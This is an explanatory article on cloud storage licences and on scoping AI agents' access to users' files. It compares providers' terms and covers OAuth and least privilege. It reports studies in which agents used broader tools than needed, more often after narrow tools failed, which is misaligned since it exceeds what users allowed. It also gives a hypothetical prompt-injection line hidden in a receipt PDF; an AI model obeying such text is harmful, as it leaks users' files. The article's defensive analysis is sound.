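# Cloud storage licences and how to write file-access permissions for AI agents

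## What a storage licence and an agent permission each grant

Cloud storage keeps people's files on a company's computers so that they can open them from different devices. The company, such as Google (for Drive) or Dropbox, is the storage provider. Its terms of service normally include a content licence, a clause that lets the provider do listed things with a user's files, such as copying them for backup, while the user keeps ownership.

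AI agents now need access to the same files. An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools to reach a goal. It can read, edit, send or delete the files in a folder. The company that offers it, the agent supplier, may be the storage provider or a different firm. Someone has to write an access clause, which states what the agent and its supplier may do with a user's files. This clause grants rather different things from the content licence, even though the licence looks like an obvious model for it.

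Suppose a user has 12,000 files in a cloud drive and asks an agent to turn a folder of 240 receipts, 2% of the files, into one spreadsheet. The agent has to list that folder, read its contents and create one new file. It doesn't need to open the other 11,760 files, or to edit, share or delete anything. A grant is overreach if it allows more files, actions, uses or time than its stated purpose needs, and a grant for even a simple job like this could allow far more.

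### Owning a file and licensing it

Google (2026) defines copyright in its terms of service as a legal right that lets the creator of an original work decide if and how others may use it, with exceptions such as fair use. A licence is permission to use the work from whoever holds that right. Granting a licence does not transfer ownership. For example, a photographer who licenses a picture to a magazine still owns the picture and can license it to other magazines unless the first licence is exclusive.

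A storage provider needs such permission because storing a file means copying it. In the United States, *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, prepare derivative works (new works based on it, such as translations) and distribute copies to the public. It also covers public performance and display, and lets the owner authorise others to do any of these things. A provider that keeps a backup on a second server is reproducing the file, and converting a document into another format may count as making a derivative work.

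In its *Judgment in Case C-433/20 Austro-Mechana* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on an Austrian copyright collecting society's claim against Strato, a cloud storage company. The court held that saving a work in cloud storage counts as reproducing it, and that the exception for private copying can apply even though someone else owns the server. But the exception is for individuals copying for private, non-commercial purposes. A company making further copies for its own purposes would have trouble qualifying, which is a good reason to get the user's permission in writing.

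Users who grant a content licence keep ownership of their content, even if the licence's wording sounds alarming. Google tells users "Your content remains yours" and asks for permission only where their intellectual property rights would otherwise restrict its use of the content.

The receipts are mostly facts (a shop, a date, a sum), and copyright protects bare facts weakly or not at all. If the layout qualifies for protection, the right probably belongs to the shop. The user therefore has very little to license. The user would mind a stranger learning which pharmacy they use and what they bought there, but a copyright licence doesn't deal with that.

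### Privacy policies and business contracts

A storage company's privacy policy governs how it collects, uses and shares personal data. Google's content licence covers only intellectual property and leaves privacy rights unchanged, while a separate sentence in the terms applies the Privacy Policy to anyone who uses the services. On its Drive help page, Google promises not to share files and data with others except as that policy describes. Someone who reads only the content licence and finds it modest has therefore learned little about who can see their files. It is just as easy to misread a licence to "reproduce" and "modify" as permission to pass files around, when it may only cover backup and reformatting.

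Which contract applies also matters. Google defines a consumer as an individual who uses its services for personal, non-commercial purposes, outside any trade or profession, and a business user as anyone else. For an account provided through work or school, the organisation's own agreement with Google may apply. The organisation's administrator can add rules and may be able to access or disable the account. If the 240 receipts are expense claims in an employer's drive, the employee may have no authority to give an agent access to them.

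A freelancer who keeps business receipts in an ordinary personal account is a business user by Google's definition, even without having negotiated any terms. The standard terms require business users, but not consumers, to cover Google's losses from third-party legal proceedings over the user's unlawful use of the service or breach of the terms.

### How an app gets into the files

Software needs a credential to open a user's files, and none of these documents provides one. For a long time, that credential was the user's own password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with giving an outside app the password. The app had to store it, typically as readable text, and got far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The user could revoke one app's access only by changing the password, which cut off all the other apps too. A break-in at any of the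 apps exposed everything the password protected.

OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with an access token: a digital credential that an app presents to use the permissions it was granted. Hardt's example is a printing service that collects a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site without ever learning the customer's username or password. Each named permission that a storage provider attaches to an app's access, such as reading files, is a scope. For an agent that works on receipts, the most common version of the process runs like this:

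1. **Request.** The agent supplier has already registered its app with the storage provider. The app sends the user's browser to the provider's authorization server, along with the app's identifier and the scopes it wants.
2. **Consent screen.** The provider logs the user in and asks whether to grant those scopes. The app never sees the password.
3. **Code.** If the user agrees, the provider sends the browser back to the app with a short-lived authorization code. Hardt recommends a maximum life of ten minutes, and the app may use the code only once.
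4. **Access token.** The app sends the code to the provider, proves its own identity where it has credentials to do so, and receives an access token. Because this exchange happens directly between app and provider, the token never passes through the browser.
5. **Call to the storage service.** The app attaches the token to each request for a file. The storage service checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then hands over the file or refuses.

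At the consent screen, a user can grant only some of the permissions an app requests. Under Hardt's standard, the provider can issue a token with fewer scopes than the app requested, provided it tells the app. In its developer guide, Google tells developers to compare the scopes granted with those requested and to turn off any feature that depends on a missing scope. According to the guide, scope controls both the resources and the operations that a token permits, so a token for Google Calendar won't open Google Contacts.

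Tokens also expire. The sample token in Hardt's standard lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour. But the provider may issue a refresh token alongside it, which the app can use to get new access tokens without another consent screen. The app's access can then continue beyond the hour, until the refresh token expires or the permission is revoked, meaning withdrawn so that nobody can use it any longer.

### What changes when the app is an agent

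A storage service treats an agent as another app. An agent calling an outside service is acting as a client application, and the established rules for client applications apply to it, according to South (2025) in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity.

The difference is in how the user gives instructions. In ordinary software the user presses a button, which South calls "a clear, auditable grant of intent". An agent has to work out what it may do from a sentence, or perhaps from a scanned invoice and a voice note. Sensible people could disagree about whether "Turn my receipts into a spreadsheet" covers a receipt in the wrong folder, or whether it allows the agent to rename the files called "scan0047".

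Some agents operate a browser or screen directly, clicking and typing as a person would. South warns that these agents bypass the permission controls that providers build into their programming interfaces, and that a service can hardly distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. If an agent opens the drive in a browser where the user has already logged in, no consent screen appears and no scope limits the agent, so it can reach whatever the user can.

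Security engineers have long dealt with uncertainty about what a program will do by giving it less power. The US standards agency NIST defines *least privilege* in its glossary as the principle of restricting users, and the processes acting for them, to the minimum access their assigned tasks require. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving each agent a role built around a task and limited to the specific data the agent needs. For the receipts, the agent would be allowed only to read one folder and create one file.

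Least privilege matters more for agents than for most software because of prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text placed in a file or page for instructions. Suppose one of the 240 receipts is a PDF from an unknown seller, containing a line in tiny type that tells any AI system to email the folder's contents to some address. A person would ignore the line or never notice it, but a language model takes in the user's request and the PDF's text together. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no inherent way of telling instructions from data. It calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an attacker with little access can trick it into using its greater access for them.

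Filters and training help, but the agency doesn't expect them to stop every attack. Computer Weekly, in *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, quoted the agency's researchers as writing that these attacks "may never be totally mitigated" the way older attacks on databases can be. It therefore makes sense to plan for an agent that is sometimes fooled. If that agent can read only the receipts folder, it can leak 240 receipts, rather than all 12,000 files on the drive.

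### What the law allows, what the software can do, what the user asked for

"May the agent open this file?" can be about what a company may legally do, what software can technically do, or what the user asked for. People often confuse these questions, and the answers can differ for the same file at the same moment.

The legal answer comes from legislation and from contracts: the content licence, the privacy policy, the agent supplier's own terms, and the storage provider's rules for outside apps. For example, Google's developer policy for Workspace, which includes Drive, prohibits app suppliers from selling user data or using it to train any AI model except one personalised for that user. These bans apply however much the supplier's token can read. The policy won't physically stop a supplier from copying the receipts into a training set, but it entitles Google to cut off the supplier's access.

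Tokens, scopes and any other controls the provider or supplier has built determine what the software can do. These controls need not match the contracts. A token may give access to all 12,000 files even though the supplier has promised to touch only one folder, and a supplier may have broad legal rights over files that its software can't reach.

The user's request is the narrowest of the three, and OAuth captures it badly. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank payment to explain why. A scope can let an agent make transfers, but it can't express "transfer $100 to Bob", so every transfer looks equally permitted to the bank. A spending cap doesn't fix this, because a $500 limit would still let the agent pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. Sharma and colleagues don't think ever finer scopes would solve the problem either, because some values, such as a quarter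 of the account balance, aren't known until the task is under way. They want each service to work out from the user's stated task which calls it should expect, and to stop and ask the user about any others. Their design assumes that the task is unambiguous, which is part of what's in doubt with the receipts.

Overreach can occur in the supplier's terms, the token or the agent's actions, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. The terms might let the supplier keep the text of the receipts to improve its products. The token might give access to the entire drive. Even if the terms and the token are both narrow, the agent needs some permission to write files, and it might create a dozen spreadsheets when the user wanted one.

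There is decent evidence that agents overreach within the permissions they hold. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broader ones. Any of the six could do the job alone. They sometimes made narrow tools fail for reasons unrelated to permission, such as a connection error. Six of the eleven models tested used a broader tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of cases, and the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

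GPT-5.2 turned to a broader tool more often after failures. It did so immediately in 5 cases, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The study's percentages shouldn't be applied to a drive full of receipts, because none of its eight subject areas was personal file storage and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The reaction to failure is still a worry there, because scans often fail to open.

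In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), telling agents how powerful each tool is reduced the premature use of broader tools in every model where such use was measurable, by half to two thirds in the larger ones. For most models, however, the information mainly delayed the use of stronger tools until the agent had tried the standard ones. Combining it with an explicit instruction to use the least privilege worked better than either measure alone, but the paper still concludes that software has to enforce the limit.

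## Reading a cloud storage licence

A storage licence can be useful for writing an access clause only if it is still in force, and it's easy to pick up an old one.

### Finding the current terms

ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, displayed a Google clause in a record it marked as verified on 10 May 2026. The clause gives Google "(and those we work with)" a worldwide licence for many acts, from hosting a user's file to performing it publicly. Google's *Privacy & Terms* (2017) lists the same acts and includes "promoting" Google's services among the purposes. But Google replaced that wording with an itemised licence on 31 March 2020, and the terms in force since 30 July 2026 keep the 2020 licence almost word for word.

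Anyone who judges Google by the older clause will get some things wrong, because the current terms add two conditions. Google may publish or publicly display a file only if the user has made it visible to others, and it may promote its services only with content that the user has shared publicly.

Official pages can be out of date too. Google's Drive help page still attributes the sentence "what belongs to you stays yours" to its terms of service, but that sentence comes from the Google Drive terms of January 2019 and isn't in the current ones.

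The safest course is to open the provider's own terms and check the effective date, the country version and any extra terms for the product. For example, Google publishes separate versions of its general terms for the United States and Denmark. Drive users also accept the Google Drive Additional Terms, which took effect on 22 October 2025 (Google, 2025). If these conflict with the general terms, the Drive terms take precedence.

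The terms of Dropbox (2025) took effect on 7 January 2025, and a new version replaces them on 1 January 2027. Apple's iCloud agreement, *Welcome to iCloud*, has a revision date of 15 September 2025.

The current version of Microsoft's consumer agreement, which covers OneDrive storage, took effect on 30 September 2026. Microsoft's (2026) summary of the most notable changes lists none to the "Your Content" section, which contains the licence, but mentions small edits for clarity throughout the agreement. Microsoft used nearly the same words for the licence in its 2015 agreement. The fuller wording below comes from the version Microsoft (2025) published the year before the current one.

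### Comparing the four licences

A content licence lists the acts it permits and has a purpose clause, which sets out what the company may do them for. The purpose clause usually matters more than the acts, though the acts tend to alarm people. For example, a company reproduces a photo whether it copies it onto a backup server or a billboard.

| Provider | Permitted acts | Purpose clause | Who else may act | Stated duration | What ends the licence |
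|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Host, copy, distribute, communicate and use; modify and make derivative works; publish, perform or display publicly if the user has made the file visible to others | Operate and improve the services; develop new technologies and services; promote services with publicly shared content (ruled out for Drive) | Other users, so that sharing works; contractors with signed agreements | As long as intellectual property rights protect the content | Expiry of those rights; deleting a file only obliges Google to stop making it public |
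| Dropbox | Host, back up, share on request, access, store and scan | Provide a list of features "and other features" | Affiliates and "trusted third parties" | None | Not stated |
| Microsoft | "Use", with copying, retaining, transmitting, reformatting, displaying and distributing as examples | Whatever is necessary to provide and protect the services and to improve Microsoft's products | Not stated in the licence | None | Not stated; after an account closes, Microsoft deletes the content or disconnects it from the user |
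| Apple | For shared or public content only: use, copy, distribute, modify, adapt, translate, publish, perform and display | Solely the purpose for which the user shared it | Not stated in the licence | None | Not stated; Apple deletes stored data some time after an account ends |

Google narrows its general licence in the Drive terms by promising not to use Drive content "for marketing or promotional campaigns". The general terms would allow Google to promote itself with publicly shared content, so the two conflict and the Drive promise takes precedence.

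Another sentence in the Drive terms is harder to interpret. It describes Google's general licence as one "to operate and improve the Google Drive services", and doesn't mention developing new technologies. A user could argue that this narrows the licence for Drive files. Google could reply that the sentence only summarises another document and doesn't change its terms. The user's argument might succeed, but someone assessing the licence should assume that it also covers developing new technologies.

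Microsoft's list of acts is less definite because it follows the words "for example". The grant's opening phrase, "To the extent necessary", does limit it. That limit is real when the purpose is to provide storage, which requires only some acts, but much weaker when the purpose is to improve Microsoft's products, which include far more than OneDrive. Microsoft does promise not to use people's documents, photos or other personal files to target advertising.

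Apple's licence looks the narrowest, since it covers only content in areas that the public, or people the user has chosen, can reach. It doesn't cover a private receipt in iCloud Drive, but Apple still has to copy that receipt to store it. Its permission to do so seems to come from the service description, where the user agrees that Apple will store content on its own or other companies' servers. A separate paragraph lets Apple alter content to meet the technical requirements of networks and devices. That paragraph refers to "the license herein", though the licence doesn't cover private files. The drafting is untidy, but a customer who turned on cloud backup has clearly agreed to copying.

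Terms outside the "License from You" paragraph of Apple's agreement also apply to private files. Apple may access, use, preserve or disclose any content if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to enforce the agreement, deal with security or technical problems, or protect someone's rights or safety. It may also screen, modify or remove content that it finds "otherwise objectionable".

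Software can limit a provider more tightly than its terms do. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection setting extends end-to-end encryption to files in iCloud Drive. When it is on, Apple can't recover the files for a user who loses the keys, regardless of what the agreement allows Apple to do with those files.

### Matching permissions to functions

One way to read a licence is to find, for each permission, the part of the service that would break without it. Most of the alarming verbs describe routine operations.

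| Permission | Storage function that needs it |
|---|---|
| Host, store, retain, reproduce | Keeping the file, backing it up, copying it to the user's other devices |
| Transmit, communicate, distribute | Sending the file to the user's devices and to people the user shares it with |
| Modify, reformat, adapt, make derivative works | Converting formats; making thumbnails and previews |
| Translate | None for storage; a translation feature needs it when the user asks for a translation |
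| Publish, display or perform publicly | Opening a file or playing a video from a public link |
| Sublicense to other users | Letting the recipient of a shared photo view or save it |
| Sublicense to contractors | Letting outside companies run servers or support the service |
| Scan or analyse | Search, text recognition in scans, detection of malware |
| "Use" | **None of its own**; only the purpose clause limits it |
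| Improve the service | Partly needed, for example to fix previews that fail |
| Improve the company's other products | **None** |
| Personalise advertising | **None** |
| Develop new technologies and services | **None** |
| Promote the company's services | **None** |

Sublicensing means passing some of the licensed rights on to someone else. Google may sublicense only to other users, so that the services work as designed, and to contractors that have signed agreements consistent with its terms. A firm that a user hires to sort receipts is not Google's contractor, so it gets no rights from this clause and needs permission from the user. The user can give that permission because Google's licence is non-exclusive.

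"Use" is the vaguest word in these licences. It could cover printing a file, quoting it or feeding it to a program. Google and Microsoft both rely on their purpose clauses to limit it. If the purpose clause is also broad, as with "developing new technologies and services", little besides the privacy policy and the law limits the grant.

A permission that serves no storage function isn't necessarily overreach. Google wrote its general licence for all its services, including Search and Maps, and someone who posts a review on Maps expects other people to see it. A permission also doesn't prove that the company uses it. The licence lets Google analyse content to customise ads, and users can change or turn off this customisation in their settings, but the clause doesn't establish whether any Drive file has ever affected an ad. It does show what Google could do without asking again, which a user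 with 12,000 stored files can reasonably care about.

### How long the permission lasts

Of the four, only Google states a duration. Its licence lasts for as long as intellectual property rights protect the content. In the United States, copyright in an individual's work generally runs for 70 years after the author's death. If someone writes a document at 40 and dies at 85, Google's licence to it can last 115 years.

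Deleting a document doesn't shorten the licence. When a user removes content, Google promises only to stop making it publicly available "in a reasonable amount of time". That promise has exceptions, such as a photo that a friend has already copied into their own account.

The rule for Drive used to be different. Under the 2019 Drive terms, Google kept its licence after a user left "unless you delete your content". The current Drive terms have no such sentence, so the longer period in the general terms applies, and Drive users are worse off on paper. Users of Google's other services may have gained a little, because under the 2017 general terms the licence continued after someone stopped using a service, with no end date.

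The practical loss is smaller than 115 years suggests. A right to copy a file is of little use to a company that no longer has the file, and Google promises on its help page to keep Drive data "only as long as you ask us to keep it". It also makes sense for some of the licence to survive deletion, because otherwise Google would have no licence to keep hosting the friend's copy of the photo. But that reason only justifies a licence for copies other people hold and for backups awaiting erasure.

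The other three companies don't state when the permission ends, so the reader has to infer it from the purpose. Apple may use shared content only for the purpose for which the user shared it, so the permission should end when that purpose does. When someone stops sharing a file through iCloud, Apple removes it from iCloud Drive on everyone's devices, but not from other places where people have already copied it.

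Microsoft may act only as far as necessary, and storage is no longer necessary once the customer has left. But when an account closes, Microsoft either deletes the content or "will otherwise disassociate it" from the user. Disassociation could leave the file in existence without the owner's name attached, which would be poor protection for a receipt with a name and address printed on it. Data left over after access ends is a larger problem with agents, because they also make summaries and indexes of what they read.

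### Whether Dropbox asks for less

Dropbox's terms are worded very differently from Google's. Dropbox calls the user's files "Your Stuff" and claims no rights in them except "the limited rights that enable us to offer the Services". It doesn't mention derivative works or public performance. It describes hosting files, backing them up and sharing them when the user asks, and lists features such as comments, search, thumbnails, previews and text recognition. The user gives Dropbox permission to access, store and scan the files to provide "these and other features".

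ITPro's *Updated Dropbox T&Cs provoke anger among users* covered a 2014 revision of Dropbox's terms that tied the permissions more closely to features. Ramsey Homsany, then the company's general counsel, gave the example that Dropbox's automated systems needed permission to scan a document to show a preview of it.

Leaving out the copyright vocabulary probably makes little legal difference. Dropbox has to copy a picture and shrink it to make a thumbnail, and it has to send a file to someone else and display it when they open a shared link. Permission to provide these features would be useless without permission for those acts, so a court would probably treat that permission as implied. Dropbox's licence therefore allows roughly the same acts as Google's for the same features, and the two differ mostly in tone.

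Dropbox's licence does have a narrower purpose than Google's, since it gives Dropbox rights only to offer its services. It doesn't mention inventing new technologies or promoting the company. Dropbox couldn't use it to justify printing a customer's holiday photos in an advertisement, because no feature requires that. Under Google's general terms, whether Google could print them would depend on whether the customer had shared the photos publicly and whether they were in Drive.

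But other parts of the permission are loose. "Other features" is open-ended, and Dropbox says elsewhere in its terms that it will add features from time to time, so each new feature could expand what the user has agreed to without any change to the clause. The permission also extends to Dropbox's affiliates (other companies in its group) and to "trusted third parties we work with". Dropbox doesn't define "trusted" there, whereas Google requires its contractors to have signed agreements consistent with its terms. Dropbox may well have such contracts too, but it doesn't promise them in this clause.

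Dropbox's permission is legally narrower in purpose but vaguer about who else may act. Its feature list is still the better model for explaining a permission to ordinary users, who can picture a thumbnail more easily than a derivative work. An agent supplier that copied the words "and other features" would be asking for much more than Dropbox does, since an agent's next feature might be sending email or deleting duplicates.

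### Connecting outside software to Dropbox

Dropbox lets users link "third-party features and integrations", which would normally include an agent from another company. It makes the user responsible for accessing and using them, and accepts no responsibility for anything the third party does or fails to do. If a connected agent misreads "tidy up the receipts" and deletes the folder, the user's complaint is against the agent's supplier, under that supplier's terms. Microsoft takes much the same position, with users assuming all the risk and liability arising from their use of outside apps.

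Dropbox also tells users, "Don't share your account credentials or give others access to your account." The same terms let users link apps that other companies run, so the second half of this rule can't forbid all such apps, though it might if taken literally. The sensible reading is that a user may connect an agent through Dropbox's own authorisation process but may not hand over the password.

An agent that works in a browser where the user has already logged in is a harder case. The user hasn't shared a password, and it's debatable whether software counts as "others". But if the browser runs on the agent supplier's servers, another company clearly has a working session in the account. Relying on the ambiguity would be reckless, and an access clause can avoid it by requiring the official connection.

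The other providers also have account rules. Apple bans interfering with or disrupting iCloud, and gives "accessing the Service through any automated means, like scripts or web crawlers" as an example. This wording is broad enough to put a browser agent at risk of breaking the rule, though one could argue that it bans only automation that causes disruption. Microsoft forbids users to transfer their credentials to "another user or entity". It also applies its code of conduct when people use AI services that act autonomously, so a user can't expect to be excused by blaming the software.

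### What Dropbox would pay

Where the law allows, Dropbox excludes liability for lost data, even if Dropbox is at fault. It limits any remaining liability to $20 or the amount the user has paid under the current plan, whichever is greater. For someone on a free plan with 12,000 files, $20 is about a sixth of a cent per file.

Local law can give users more protection. Dropbox doesn't exclude liability for its own fraud, and it accepts liability to consumers in the EU and the UK for reasonably foreseeable losses caused by its failure to use reasonable care and skill. The $20 limit doesn't apply to EU consumers where their law prohibits it.

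Google's cap is higher, though Google has lowered it. The current US terms limit Google's total liability to $200 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, for all users. The January 2022 version set the limit at $500 or 125% of those fees, and applied it only to business users and organisations. Apple names no sum and disclaims even direct losses from deleted data, except where they result from causes such as its own failure to use reasonable skill and care.

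These amounts don't depend on the value of the files, and none of them covers an outside agent's mistakes. A user who wants compensation for those mistakes has to look for it in the agent supplier's terms. A separate backup is likely to protect the user better than any of these clauses.

### The Dropbox terms from January 2027

Dropbox announced its next terms in the summer of 2026. In a help article, Dropbox (2026) lists the key changes, and the permission over users' files isn't among them. It also says that for many users the updates don't change how it uses or shares their data. The article only summarises the key changes, so anyone relying on the file permission after 1 January should compare its full wording in the new terms with the 2025 text.

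The listed changes mostly concern accounts. Users will be able to reach several personal and team workspaces through one account, and the revised Privacy Policy explains what team administrators can see. This could matter for an agent because a user who thinks of "my Dropbox" as one place may have an employer's files there alongside their own. The minimum age rises to 18, from 13 in the United States and 16 elsewhere.

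Anyone who rejects the new terms must cancel and delete their account before the terms take effect, since keeping it counts as agreement. Dropbox will be able to close free accounts after six months of inactivity, down from twelve, though it will still give notice first. The current terms measure inactivity by whether "you" have accessed the services, so it is unclear whether an agent that reads the receipts folder every month would keep the account open.

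## Judging whether the terms overreach

A provider can need every act its licence lists and still be free to use the files for something else. Four questions catch most of what can go wrong:

1. Is each act needed? Some feature the user wants should stop working without it.
2. Is the purpose closed? A reader should be able to name uses that the clause rules out. "To store your files and show them to you" rules out a great deal, and "to improve our services" rules out very little.
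3. Can the use change without fresh consent? Almost every company reserves the right to amend its terms. The thing to check is whether it can put files it already holds to a new use just by publishing new terms or launching a new product.
4. Does the licence end? Deleting the file, closing the account or disconnecting the app should end it, for copies and summaries as well as for the original.

A bad answer doesn't prove that a clause is unlawful or that the company has done anything wrong. Some bad answers do users little harm. A missing end date, for example, hardly matters if the company does erase the files. An open-ended purpose is worse because it undermines the other answers. If a company may use someone's files to "develop new technologies", it can call almost any act necessary for that purpose, and it may not need to change its terms before using the files in a new way.

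### Dropbox in 2011

In the summer of 2011, Dropbox announced terms giving it "worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicenseable rights" to copy and distribute users' files, prepare derivative works from them and display them publicly. The terms, which Martin Paul Eve quoted on eve.gd, allowed this only "to the extent reasonably necessary for the Service" and granted the licence "solely to enable us to technically administer, display, and operate the Services".

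Most of the complaints were about the licensing language. In a blog post of 6 July 2011, *What's yours stays yours*, Dropbox conceded that "derivative works" and "sublicensable" could sound too broad. It said it had never wanted more rights than it needed to run the service, and it rewrote the clause from scratch.

The new text gave Dropbox only "the limited rights that are needed to run the Services", with examples such as hosting, thumbnails, document previews and backups. The permission extended to "trusted third parties" such as Amazon, which supplied the storage space, again only to provide the service. Dropbox also promised that, "no matter how the Services change", it would not share content with others, including law enforcement, unless the user told it to. Its Privacy Policy listed the rare exceptions.

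The rewrite probably changed how the clause read more than what Dropbox could do. The first version already allowed each act only as needed and limited the purpose with the word "solely". Neither version gave an end date. The promise about sharing was a real gain because it would still hold when Dropbox added products, but its exceptions were in a privacy policy, which a company can also amend.

Eve raised a different objection, which friendlier wording doesn't answer. Eve accepted that "reasonably necessary" would probably stop Dropbox from appropriating anyone's work, but the terms also required users to hold the rights they were licensing. Someone with a library subscription may keep a copy of a journal article but has no right to license it to Dropbox. Most people's drives are full of such files, and the 240 receipts are another example. Many users therefore can't grant a company a broad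 copyright licence over their whole drive.

### Google Drive in 2012

Google launched Drive in April 2012 under its general terms, and by the end of the day bloggers and Twitter users were criticising the licence. Liedtke (2012) quoted the clause in *Hubbub over content rights greets Google Drive*, written for the Associated Press. It gave Google a worldwide licence to "use, host, store, reproduce, modify, create derivative works", and to publish, perform, display and distribute what users uploaded. Many readers took this to mean that Google would own their files. The New York Times advised the roughly 1,000 people in its newsroom not to store files on Drive until the issue was clearer.

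Google replied that the terms "enable us to give you the services you want", such as sharing a document or opening it on another device. This was a good answer to the complaint about ownership, since users kept their intellectual property rights under the sentences just before the licence. The same terms had covered Gmail since 1 March without comparable complaints, although people routinely email documents and photos. The verbs in the licence also had ordinary explanations. According to Liedtke, Google needed the right to "publicly perform" a video so that its owner could watch it in an internet cafe.

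Corynne McSherry, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Liedtke that such licences were common. She called them "an artifact of copyright laws that no longer work in our modern world" and saw no evil intent.

But the defence covers only the acts the licence permits. Winder, in *Google Drive*, an article for ITPro, agreed that users kept ownership but objected to the licence's purpose and duration. Google could use the files for "operating, promoting and improving" its services and for developing new ones, and the licence continued after a user left. Neither storage nor sharing requires any of that. Winder got no comment from Google before publication.

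Google didn't rewrite the clause in response. The promotion wording lasted until the 2020 licence, which kept the right to develop new technologies.

### WeTransfer in 2025

WeTransfer, a Dutch service for sending large files, announced new terms on 1 July 2025. They applied to new users at once and were due to bind existing customers from 8 August. The German technology site heise printed the old, withdrawn and final clauses together in *Wetransfer wanted to grab rights to all files*.

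The withdrawn clause gave WeTransfer a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, transferable, sub-licensable license" to use content for operating, developing, commercialising and improving the service "or new technologies or services". This included improving "machine learning models that enhance our content moderation process". WeTransfer could also make derivative works and perform content publicly, without paying users.

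Artists and writers feared that the company would train AI on their work or sell it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported more specific worries. Ashley Lynch, who works in film post-production, pointed out that the terms would conflict with confidentiality agreements that professionals sign with clients. Ben Prangell, a solicitor, warned of the risk to people who send technical drawings, because a loss of secrecy can affect a patent.

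WeTransfer backed down on 15 July. According to The Next Web's *How WeTransfer reignited fears about training AI on user data* (2025), the company said it didn't train AI on users' content or sell their files. It had considered using AI for content moderation but had never built the feature. The replacement clause is much shorter and grants "a royalty-free license to use your content" for "operating, developing, and improving the service", in line with the privacy policy.

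The alarm over WeTransfer's terms had a better basis than the alarms of 2011 and 2012. The word "including" made moderation one example among unnamed others, and "new technologies or services" could cover almost anything, though the company may well have had only moderation in mind. But most of this wasn't new. The clause in force before July already let WeTransfer make derivative works and use files for "commercializing" its services, and it continued to apply after deletion to files in archived storage.

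The replacement clause also leaves a gap. Moderation is part of the service, so "improving the service" could cover training a moderation model on customers' files. WeTransfer has said publicly that it doesn't currently do this, but the clause doesn't forbid it.

| Clause | Acts tied to need | Purpose closed | New uses without fresh consent | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropbox, first 2011 text | Yes | Yes | Only as the storage service grows | None stated |
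| Dropbox, rewritten | Yes | Yes | As above, with a promise not to share | None stated |
| Google, 2012 | **No** | **No**: promotion and new services | Yes | **None**: continues after the user leaves |
| WeTransfer, before July 2025 | **No** | **No**: "commercializing" | Yes | Survives deletion for archived copies |
| WeTransfer, withdrawn | **No** | **No**: new technologies | Yes | **None**: perpetual |
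| WeTransfer, final | Only "use" | Partly: this service, but "developing" it too | Yes, within the service | None stated |

### Connecting stored files to an AI feature

When users connect a drive to an AI feature, they let it search the drive and bring what it finds into a conversation. That material then comes under the AI feature's terms, which may be much looser than the drive's.

In its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, Google promises not to train generative AI models outside Photos on people's personal data in Photos. But if a user connects Photos to another Google service, that service's policies apply. Google may then train on summaries and inferences based on the user's library, though not directly on the images and audio themselves.

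In the July 2026 version of its privacy policy, Google promised without exception not to personalise ads using content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. The version that took effect on 16 October makes an exception for people who choose to share this data with Google services that carry personalised advertising. Ghedin (2026) compared the two wordings in *Blink and you missed it*.

*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), by the Taiwan-based community anoni.net, describes two further edits. Under the first, users may allow Search or Gemini to access data from the three services, and Search may process some of it to personalise content, "including ads". The second adds "personalized content from Google services" to the things Google may base ads on.

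The main route is Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Google's AI draw on a user's other apps. If someone asks Search about a hotel booking, it can find the confirmation in Gmail and suggest things to do nearby. Google says that connecting apps is opt-in and that ads won't be based directly on the inbox or photo library. But its help page says that Search may refer to summaries, excerpts and inferences from them, and that the "same info may be used to show you ads".

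This distinction doesn't protect much, because if Search reduces a hotel confirmation to a city and three dates, an advertiser of local restaurants would need little else. Google has two firmer limits. It gives advertisers no access to the inbox or photos, and it doesn't personalise ads by sensitive categories such as health, so an emailed pharmacy receipt shouldn't lead to ads for medicine.

People who connected their apps before October have the best complaint. TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026) dates Personal Intelligence to January 2026 for paying subscribers and March for all US users. Someone who connected Gmail in March did so while the privacy policy ruled out ads based on Gmail content, but the same connection now falls within the exception. Google said in March that the feature would stay free of ads for the time being and that it expected to add them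 later. The change therefore wasn't a complete surprise, but announcing that expectation isn't the same as asking people again.

In the July policy, Google promised to ask for consent before using information for a purpose the policy doesn't cover. The promise gives little protection if Google can add the purpose to the policy first.

For Drive, the exception seems to have been mostly preparation, since anoni.net found that users couldn't yet connect Drive to Search as of 1 November. They can connect it to Gemini, but Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying questions and answers rule out using Gemini chats for ads, and Google promises to tell users clearly if that changes. Ghedin's warning that anything shared with Gemini can be used for ads therefore goes too far. However, this protection is weaker when Gemini passes data to another Google service, because the data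 then falls under the general privacy policy, which now contains the exception.

Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*, noted that information from a connected app may remain in Search Services History even after the user disconnects the app or deletes the original email. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* lists personalised ads and AI training among the uses of that history. A user who wants to stop these uses has to delete the history as well.

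All this is easy to miss on Google's own pages. The Photos hub still opens with the statement that personal data in Photos "is never used for ads", and the exception appears further down.

### Who may read the connected files

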